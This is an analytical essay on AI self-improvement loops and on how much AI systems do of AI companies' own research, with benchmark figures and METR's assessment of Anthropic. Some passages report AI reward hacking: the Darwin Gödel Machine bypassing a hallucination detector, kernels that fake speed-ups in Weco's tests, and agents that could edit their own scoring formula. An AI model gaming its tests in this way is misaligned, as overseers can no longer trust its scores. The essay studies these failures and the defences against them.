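| Algorithms and infrastructure | AlphaEvolve | The problem, the scoring program, the language models |
| Training recipe | AutoResearch | The data, the scoring method, the length of each run |
| Agent code | Darwin Gödel Machine | The language models, the benchmark, the rules for choosing which version to change |
| Agent code | AIDE² | The language models, the tasks, the budgets, the agent that does the rewriting |

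### Loops that change the weights

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from random play, without any human games. Its network suggested moves and predicted the winner. A search program used the network to look several moves ahead, which produced better moves than the network alone, and training adjusted the network to match those moves and predict the actual results. The better network then made the search stronger, so each gain helped produce the next. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But the loop depended on the rules of Go, which determine the winner of every game automatically and without error, and it could improve the program only at Go.

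A language model needs problems to train on, and in Absolute Zero (2025) the model writes them itself. In one kind of task, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the correct output. The model must then predict that output without running the program. R-Zero (2025) trains two copies of a model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that attempts them. The challenger earns the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, as the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 explains in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026). This reward automates the search for problems of the right difficulty. With R-Zero, a model with 4 billion weights gained an average of 6.5 points on maths benchmarks and 7.5 on general reasoning benchmarks.

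SEAL, from MIT, also changes how the model learns. Given a new text, the model writes training examples based on it and can suggest settings such as the learning rate. A program fine-tunes the model on these examples and tests the result, and reinforcement learning rewards the material that led to the best scores. After two rounds, accuracy on questions about the texts rose from 32.7 to 47.0 per cent. The method takes a lot of compute because each set of material needs its own fine-tuning run and test. Repeated updates can also make the model forget what it learned earlier.

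### Loops that change designs, algorithms and recipes

Neural architecture search was an early attempt to automate the design of neural networks. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose image classifiers, and rewarded it according to how accurate each classifier was after training. The best of 12,800 proposals roughly matched the best human designs. Later researchers found that choosing at random from a similar set of parts could do about as well as a leading search method. People had chosen those parts, and their choices probably accounted for much of the success.

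Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches over programs instead. Gemini models propose edits to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which versions to build on. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by 23 per cent. A kernel is a small program that does a basic calculation on a chip. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, this cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent. A kernel that is 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so this one must have accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

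These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale. They also feed back into AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, the model whose training it sped up. But if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the field as a whole gains 1 per cent about every three days. Training a model 1 per cent faster also doesn't make it better at finding the next kernel, although the company can use the time it saves.

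In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, a simple loop for improving training recipes. A coding agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. Karpathy reported that about 20 changes found over two days cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11 per cent. Saponati's *research loops and self-improvement* describes similar experiments that divide the code into files the agent may change and files it may not, such as the one containing the formula that measures the model's error. An agent that could edit that formula could improve its score without improving the model.

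A larger system, A-Evolve-Training, ran all the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks, with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and came 8th out of roughly 4,000. The top human entry scored 0.87. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this as the closest published system to AI that develops AI from end to end. People still set its objective and the range of changes it could try.

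### Agents that rewrite their own code

Changing a model's weights is expensive, but an agent also depends on its harness, the ordinary code around the model that manages its tools, memory and prompts. A coding agent can edit this code itself. Zhang and colleagues started the Darwin Gödel Machine with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, a program picked an agent from an archive and gave it the logs of its own test results. The agent proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version went into the archive if it could still edit code.

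Keeping weaker versions was important. The program favoured agents that scored well and had few descendants, but it could pick any agent, and some ancestors of the best one had scored worse than their own parents. The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent. When the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, the best score was 23 per cent.

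The agents made sensible improvements, such as learning to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose between them. Some of these improvements carried over to other models. The new harness from the SWE-bench run raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which that run had not used, from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. But on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a harness developed with o3-mini raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. That harness may mostly have compensated for o3-mini's particular weaknesses.

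### AIDE² step by step

The startup Weco AI applied the idea to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, AIDE², which has two loops.

The inner agent receives some code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a machine learning model. It writes new versions, fixes bugs and refines promising attempts until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, then submits one solution. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions of the inner agent, rewrites the best one, and has the result tested on a set of research tasks. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model that did at least as well as more expensive ones on these tasks within the budgets. The outer agent ran on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7, which Weco could afford because proposing a rewrite cost much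 less than testing it.

Two rules make it harder to get a good grade without improving. The inner agent sees only a public score while it works, but it is graded on hidden data. Every version has the same budget for a given task, so a version can't win by using more resources. A rewrite replaces the current best version only if its average score on the hidden data is higher.

Weco ran the system for eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which set new best grades, together raising the best from 0.703 to 0.778. The comparison agent, which Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

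The original agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt, while the final agent, from step 85, explores more widely. It switches between five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which typically made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more money for further attempts. An added rule, meant to avoid lucky high scores, did not change which solution the agent chose in any of the later tests.

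Weco then tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

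The gains over the starting agent are convincing, especially since they extended to weather forecasting, which was nothing like the tasks in the run. The lead over human engineers is less convincing, because the final agent and the human-tuned one are level on FML-Bench and close on MLE-Bench, and the weather result comes from three attempts at one task. The clearest win is on ALE-Bench, but the human-tuned agent did no better there than the stripped-down agent that AIDE² started from, so it may simply be weak at programming contests. Weco also built both of the agents being compared.

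Reward hacking fell during the run, although the grades did not measure it. Weco tested this by asking the agents to speed up chip kernels, a kind of task the loop had not used, and then putting each kernel into real training code. Weco counted a kernel as reward hacking if it crashed there or kept less than half of its measured speed-up. The rate was 55 per cent for the starting agent, 32 per cent for the final one and 39 per cent for the human-tuned agent.

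These rates correspond to 21, 12 and 15 of only 38 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the three-case difference from the human-tuned agent could easily be chance. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is a line the loop added to every code-writing prompt, reminding the model that hidden data would decide its score.

### Is the improved system better at making improvements?

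The eight-day run does not show whether an AI system can improve itself in a closed loop, because the same human-tuned outer agent did all the rewriting. The inner agent improved but never took over that job. Weco calls the run recursive because each round edits the last accepted version of the code. Under the definition used here, a gain must also make the system better at producing the next gain.

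An experiment could test for recursive gains by giving an old improver and a new one the same job. Both would start from the same agent, use the same language model and have the same budget, which would also cover tests. Researchers would repeat the runs many times and compare the resulting agents on tasks that neither improver had seen. If the new improver did better, the loop would have produced a recursive gain. To see whether such gains continue, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with later generations.

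The best positive evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made every change, so the improver itself never improved. The best agent from this version scored 39 per cent on SWE-bench and 28 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 50 and 38 per cent when each agent modified itself. Gains also tapered off sooner with the fixed improver. On SWE-bench, only 32.5 per cent of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system.

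This is a sign of recursive gain, but the comparison gave each improver the same number of iterations, not the same amount of compute. Agents that had learned to make several attempts at each task may have used more compute on each change. The improvement might therefore come partly from the extra compute, which any improver could use.

Weco's ignition test is closer to the ideal experiment. Weco gave the outer job to either the self-improved agent from step 47 or the human-tuned agent, and ran each three times for 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were almost identical, 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the human-tuned agent in about 40, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to draw a conclusion.

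The final grades may not be very informative. The original run also ended at 0.778, so all three averages could be near the limit of what harness changes can achieve on these tasks with Gemini 3 Flash. If so, a better improver would reach that limit sooner but not exceed it. The difference in speed would then be the more important result and the one that most needs repeating.

Self-improvement experiments take a long time to repeat. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Three runs on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, comparing two improvers with three runs each gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so researchers would usually miss a real advantage of 2 points. Eleven runs each would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

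Other researchers have tried to optimize the improver more directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose parent agents partly by their own scores, but an agent that codes well may not produce descendants that do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead uses a measure based on the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes into one program, so that the loop can rewrite its own method of improvement. Both approaches rightly target the ability to produce improvements, but a comparison at equal compute is still needed.

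The 2026 surveys reach similar conclusions. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the papers study improvement against a fixed outside test, with people checking the results. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a later survey with the same main title, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. The surveys cover public research, so they can't rule out stronger results inside AI companies.

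### Why loops need good, cheap checks

Most proposed changes don't help, so a loop depends heavily on its ability to reject them. Suppose 5 out of every 100 proposals are improvements. A test that accepts all 5 and 1 per cent of the others will let through about one bad change for every five good ones. If it accepts 10 per cent of the others, the bad changes will outnumber the good ones by nearly two to one. Later rounds build on each accepted change, so one mistake can send the whole search in the wrong direction.

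The tests must also take few resources to run, because a loop may need hundreds of them. Mathematics and programming suit this best. Chen and colleagues rank checks by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by software tests, then AI judges, and finally a model's own confidence. The strongest examples of self-improvement tend to use checks near the top of this ranking. This is an informal observation from the literature, and it may partly reflect where experiments are easiest to run and publish.

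A loop with no outside checks can keep changing things without improving them. In one study covered by the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models increasingly just reworded their answers. Adding a single outside check in the third round led the models to make substantive changes again.

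A model that judges its own answers tends to miss its mistakes, and a loop can make them worse, because training on a wrong answer the model has approved makes it more confident in that answer. Another study in the survey found that rewards based on confidence favour confident mistakes. Training the judge as well might help, but then something has to check the judge. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2026) observes that self-improving systems generally level off at a point that depends on the system's ability and on how well people measure improvement.

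R-Zero shows how self-made labels can deteriorate. Its problems come without an answer key, so the training program takes the solver's most common answer as correct. R-Zero reports that as the challenger wrote harder problems, the accuracy of these labels fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds, and performance eventually declined. Absolute Zero avoids this by running code to get the answers, but that limits it to problems that code can settle.

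Models that repeatedly train on their own text can also lose rare words, facts and styles, because each generation produces slightly fewer of them than the last. This problem, called model collapse, is a serious objection to a completely sealed loop, but practical systems can bring in real data or outside checks, which can help. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has established how much outside information is enough. Even reliable checks don't guarantee stability. In one study of code training with a genuine pass-or-fail test, the success rate rose and then fell sharply, sometimes almost to zero.

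Loops can also learn to exploit the test. When researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucinations, it sometimes bypassed the detector instead of making its answers more accurate, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 recounts. Hidden tests are a good defence. About a quarter of the working rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best on the public score but not on the hidden one, so a loop without hidden data might have kept them. Some of these were probably lucky rather than exploits, but they would still have been poor versions to build on. During its run, A-Evolve-Training began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign after that score kept reaching record highs while its outside results stayed flat.

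It could do this only because it had an outside score to compare with. Such a comparison doesn't reveal when a loop is working on the wrong problem. A loop with sound tests could spend months speeding up a training method that researchers are about to abandon, while every score it tracks keeps going up.

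## How much of AI companies' research work do AI systems do?

Inside AI companies, agents mostly work under researchers' direction rather than in closed loops. By the summer of 2026, agents were writing most of the code at Anthropic, and at OpenAI they were running for more hours than the research staff worked, but people at both companies still chose what to work on. No company has published the share of its research that AI does, and it isn't obvious how to calculate it. Companies instead publish quantities that are easier to measure, and these need some interpretation.

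### Who writes the code

Anthropic reports that as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more if scripts and experimental code are included. The share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

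The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show whether engineers work faster. If an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a week and now writes 200 while Claude writes 800, Claude's share is 80 per cent but total output hasn't changed. At Anthropic, though, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Judging by the two figures together, Claude's true share is probably closer to 90 per cent. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent of 8 times as much code, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024, and people who have handed most of their typing to an agent are unlikely to be typing more than before. A higher share also fits Anthropic's explanation that its tracking misses some of Claude's work and that the code not credited to Claude includes code generated by ordinary programs.

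Anthropic says the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures how much code is written, not how good it is. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though they don't all agree. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it would never have spent that time on them.

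Other companies have disclosed less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50 per cent of new code at Google. That figure includes code for products such as maps, email and phones, so it reveals little about research at Google DeepMind. The Chinese company MiniMax said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model could handle 30 to 50 per cent of the workflow of its reinforcement learning researchers, but this figure depends heavily on how one divides up a workflow.

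### How long agents run, and what they do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, covers more than coding. It announced that OpenAI had, by its own measurements, met the goal it set a year earlier of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks while people direct it. Some of these tasks would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. People still have to define the tasks. OpenAI's next, more ambitious target is an automated researcher by March 2028.

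By the most quoted measurement, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so this comes to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

An hour of an agent's time is hard to compare with an hour of a person's. An agent may write in ten minutes what would take an engineer all day, or it may spend all night on a bug it introduced itself, which adds far more to the total hours. Use also varies widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some who manage projects or build infrastructure.

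OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into the phases of research that Epoch AI had proposed, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they produced more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

The low figure for planning is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens and planning takes few of them. A researcher who follows an agent's advice on which of two projects to drop has handed over an important decision, but the advice may be only a paragraph long, while a routine rewrite of old code may take a hundred thousand tokens. Still, OpenAI also says that its people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the figure is probably not low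 only because of how output was measured.

The agents still need help with longer tasks. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The agents finished the rest without any intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases, which may well have been messier.

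Anthropic similarly measures Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks, which reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly finished the job without corrections. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic reckons this would normally have taken two to three days.

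Perhaps the most convincing of OpenAI's figures is the fall in posts to the main internal channel where its researchers ask other teams for technical support. Teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments also saw attendance decline during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Nobody had a reason to exaggerate these declines, and people don't usually stop asking for help until they can get it elsewhere. But the figures cover only troubleshooting, which is one part of research.

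### What staff believe, and what a trial found

Another approach is to ask the researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model. The median respondent estimated that they produced around 4 times as much with it as they would have without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

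There is good reason to discount such answers. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but it increased their time by 19 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut it by 20 per cent.

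The slowdown is out of date, since the developers mostly used models from late 2024 and early 2025, when agents could do far less. The error in their estimates is still relevant. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their gain would be 2.7 times instead of 4. The factor could easily be different for other people using better tools, but it is plausible that Anthropic's staff also overestimated their gain.

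METR then tried to repeat the trial and reported results in February 2026. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the data were compatible with anything from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For newly recruited developers, the estimated saving was 4 per cent. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial is likely to have missed much of the benefit.

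METR's survey of May 2026 found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's 4 times, but surveys have the weakness that METR's own trial exposed. METR (2026) also found that a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Estimating how much AI speeds up people's work gets harder as the tools improve. People who use AI for everything have no recent work without it to compare against, so they have to guess how much they would get done on their own. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code themselves.

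### Why these numbers can outrun progress

Suppose a research engineer works 40 hours a week. She spends 16 hours writing code and 24 choosing experiments, waiting for results, interpreting them and talking to colleagues. Agents then let her produce code 8 times as fast. If she still spends 16 hours a week on code, she merges 8 times as much, which matches Anthropic's figure. But she has no more time for the rest of her job, so she may not complete any more research.

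She could do better by rebalancing her week. The code for one project now takes 2 hours instead of 16, so a project takes 26 hours instead of 40, and she can finish about 1.5 times as many. To get closer to 8 times as many, she would also need agents to speed up the other 24 hours of each project.

The additional work is also likely to be less valuable. A researcher who can run ten experiments a month picks her best ten ideas. If agents let her run forty, the other thirty are ideas she would have rejected. Some will turn out well, because nobody ranks ideas perfectly, but on average she should learn less from the fortieth than from the first. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but that its available compute had also grown significantly, so agents alone don't explain even the rise in the number of experiments.

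People also have to check the additional output. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and employees had far more new ideas and tools than the company could pursue. The amount of code can therefore overstate how much agents speed up the work, since a change written in five minutes may wait three days for review.

Self-reports are also biased because people tend to remember the jobs that went well. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, a successful machine learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A researcher who applies that ratio to a whole week's work is assuming that the rest of the week's tasks suited AI equally well.

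The gains may still be large. An eightfold rise in code is compatible with research going 1.2 times as fast or 4 times as fast, and finding out which requires looking at the models the research produces.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

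The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more to the benchmarks.

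*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

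A doubling in measured progress could mean that the output of researchers and their agents has more than doubled. Suppose that half of the improvement previously came from growing compute and half from better methods and data. If compute's contribution continues at the same rate while total progress doubles, the contribution from methods and data must have tripled. This assumes a clean division that the earlier figures on efficiency don't really support, but it does suggest that research output could have grown more than measured progress.

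However, the index covers well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, and reinforcement learning improves performance most easily on such tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's own warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. It also quotes METR as saying that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model fully autonomously, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

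Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers of the full version would have had to make a judgement.

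Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company whose product is building its own successor is exciting to investors. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it relied on the company for access and free use of Anthropic's models.

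It is fair to suspect that Anthropic wants to look fast, but its earlier behaviour doesn't fit that very well. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration.

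Anthropic may have had a different reason to stay under 2. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

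The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with an earlier model, and adding its recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. People who look only at released models will therefore tend to notice the acceleration late.

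A factor of about 2 seems the best available estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing on the kind of task that benchmarks can measure. Applying this estimate to other companies would be a mistake. OpenAI has published more about how its agents spend their time, but has not given an equivalent figure for the pace of its progress.

### Measurements that would say more

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measurements that companies, governments or outside researchers could track. Some would get much closer to the question than lines of code do:

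| Measurement | What it could reveal | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people, AI, and both together on the same research tasks | Whether people still improve the result | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of capability | Whether methods are improving faster | AI may not be the cause |
| How researchers divide their time | Which work has passed to agents | Logs don't show how well the work went |
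| Defects in AI-produced work, grouped by how closely people checked it | Whether the extra output is any good | Nobody counts the defects nobody finds |
| AI's role in major research decisions | Whether agents choose as well as build | Staff may not notice how much advice they follow |
| Actions agents may take without approval | How much authority people have given up | Agents may rarely use a permission |
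| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | The share also rises when a company just buys more chips |

The last of these is a sensible measure, but it can easily rise for reasons other than automation. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff has a compute share of 80 per cent. If it buys another $4 billion of chips for a larger training run, the share rises to 86 per cent, although every researcher is doing the same job as before. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measurements together. In this example, the company could also report how it divides its compute, since automation should increase the part used to run models for its own staff.

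Researchers' time and compute efficiency are probably the most useful pair of measures for judging how much research AI does. The engineer who merges 8 times as much code would still log the same 24 hours on work other than coding, so the code count would no longer be misleading. If time logs showed people moving out of design and analysis as well, and efficiency began to rise much faster than its historical rate, it would be hard to argue that agents were only producing more code.

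Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the division of compute and compute's share of spending relatively straightforward to report, and compute efficiency fairly feasible to measure. Tracking defects would take the most effort, because a company would have to tag AI-produced work and follow it for months. Companies may not want rivals to see how they use compute, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. In a January 2026 report, Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies.

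Better figures would not settle how to respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes several of these measurements as lagging proxies, which show automation after it has happened. It also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their agents' work, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit the agents.

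## How well do AI systems choose and carry out research?

Companies' internal figures combine the work of people and agents, so they can't show which parts of research the agents do well by themselves. Controlled tests can, and several from 2026 compare models with people on the same task. In the narrowest tests, people set the goal and the scoring, and the model only has to improve the score. In the most open ones, the model gets a question and has to work out what would count as a good answer.

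### When people set the goal

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

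The models are clearly better than people at this job, but the 52-fold speed-up is a poor guide to how much they could speed up a frontier training run. The size of a speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with, and engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains large models. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent gain on one of Gemini's kernels is closer to the size of the gains still available in that code.

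In another project from April 2026, Anthropic also left the method to the agents. The problem came from AI safety research: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The score was the share of a gap that a method recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a method that gets the strong model to 70 recovers half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents proposed their own hypotheses, shared findings with one another, and recovered 97 per cent.

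The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used roughly $18,000 of compute. That is still cheap for a result this much better. The larger problem is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so part of what the agents found may be specific to that set-up.

Methods transferred better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Working on one failure at a time, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the scores on public safety benchmarks to decide what to try next. The best methods also worked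 on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers developed methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. The researchers had at most eight hours each, so they might have beaten the agents if they'd had a month. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

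Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) calls such problems "number-go-up tasks" and points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher with a fixed goal and limited compute must still choose which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this part of research taste separately from coding. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a coding agent carried it out and reported back. All the models and human experts used the same agent, so programming skill gave no one an advantage.

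The eight real tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another that they did not use. The researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including 1.47 billion in Chinese and only 12 million in Zulu, and must pick 500 million tokens that will train a small model to predict good text in all nine. Each language counts equally, so the result depends partly on how often the researcher repeats the Zulu text.

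Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Each attempt was allowed 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. A model's "compute multiplier" is the compute the expert needed to reach a certain score divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours on the chip and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

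Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

The quality of the final result has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because progress on a task usually slows towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.91 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that scores 10 per cent higher at every point reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, half the expert's time. Its multiplier is therefore 2, although its final result is only 10 per cent better. The three-month doubling describes how fast models reach an expert's result, not how fast their research is improving.

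The models also had weaknesses that don't show up in the averages. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

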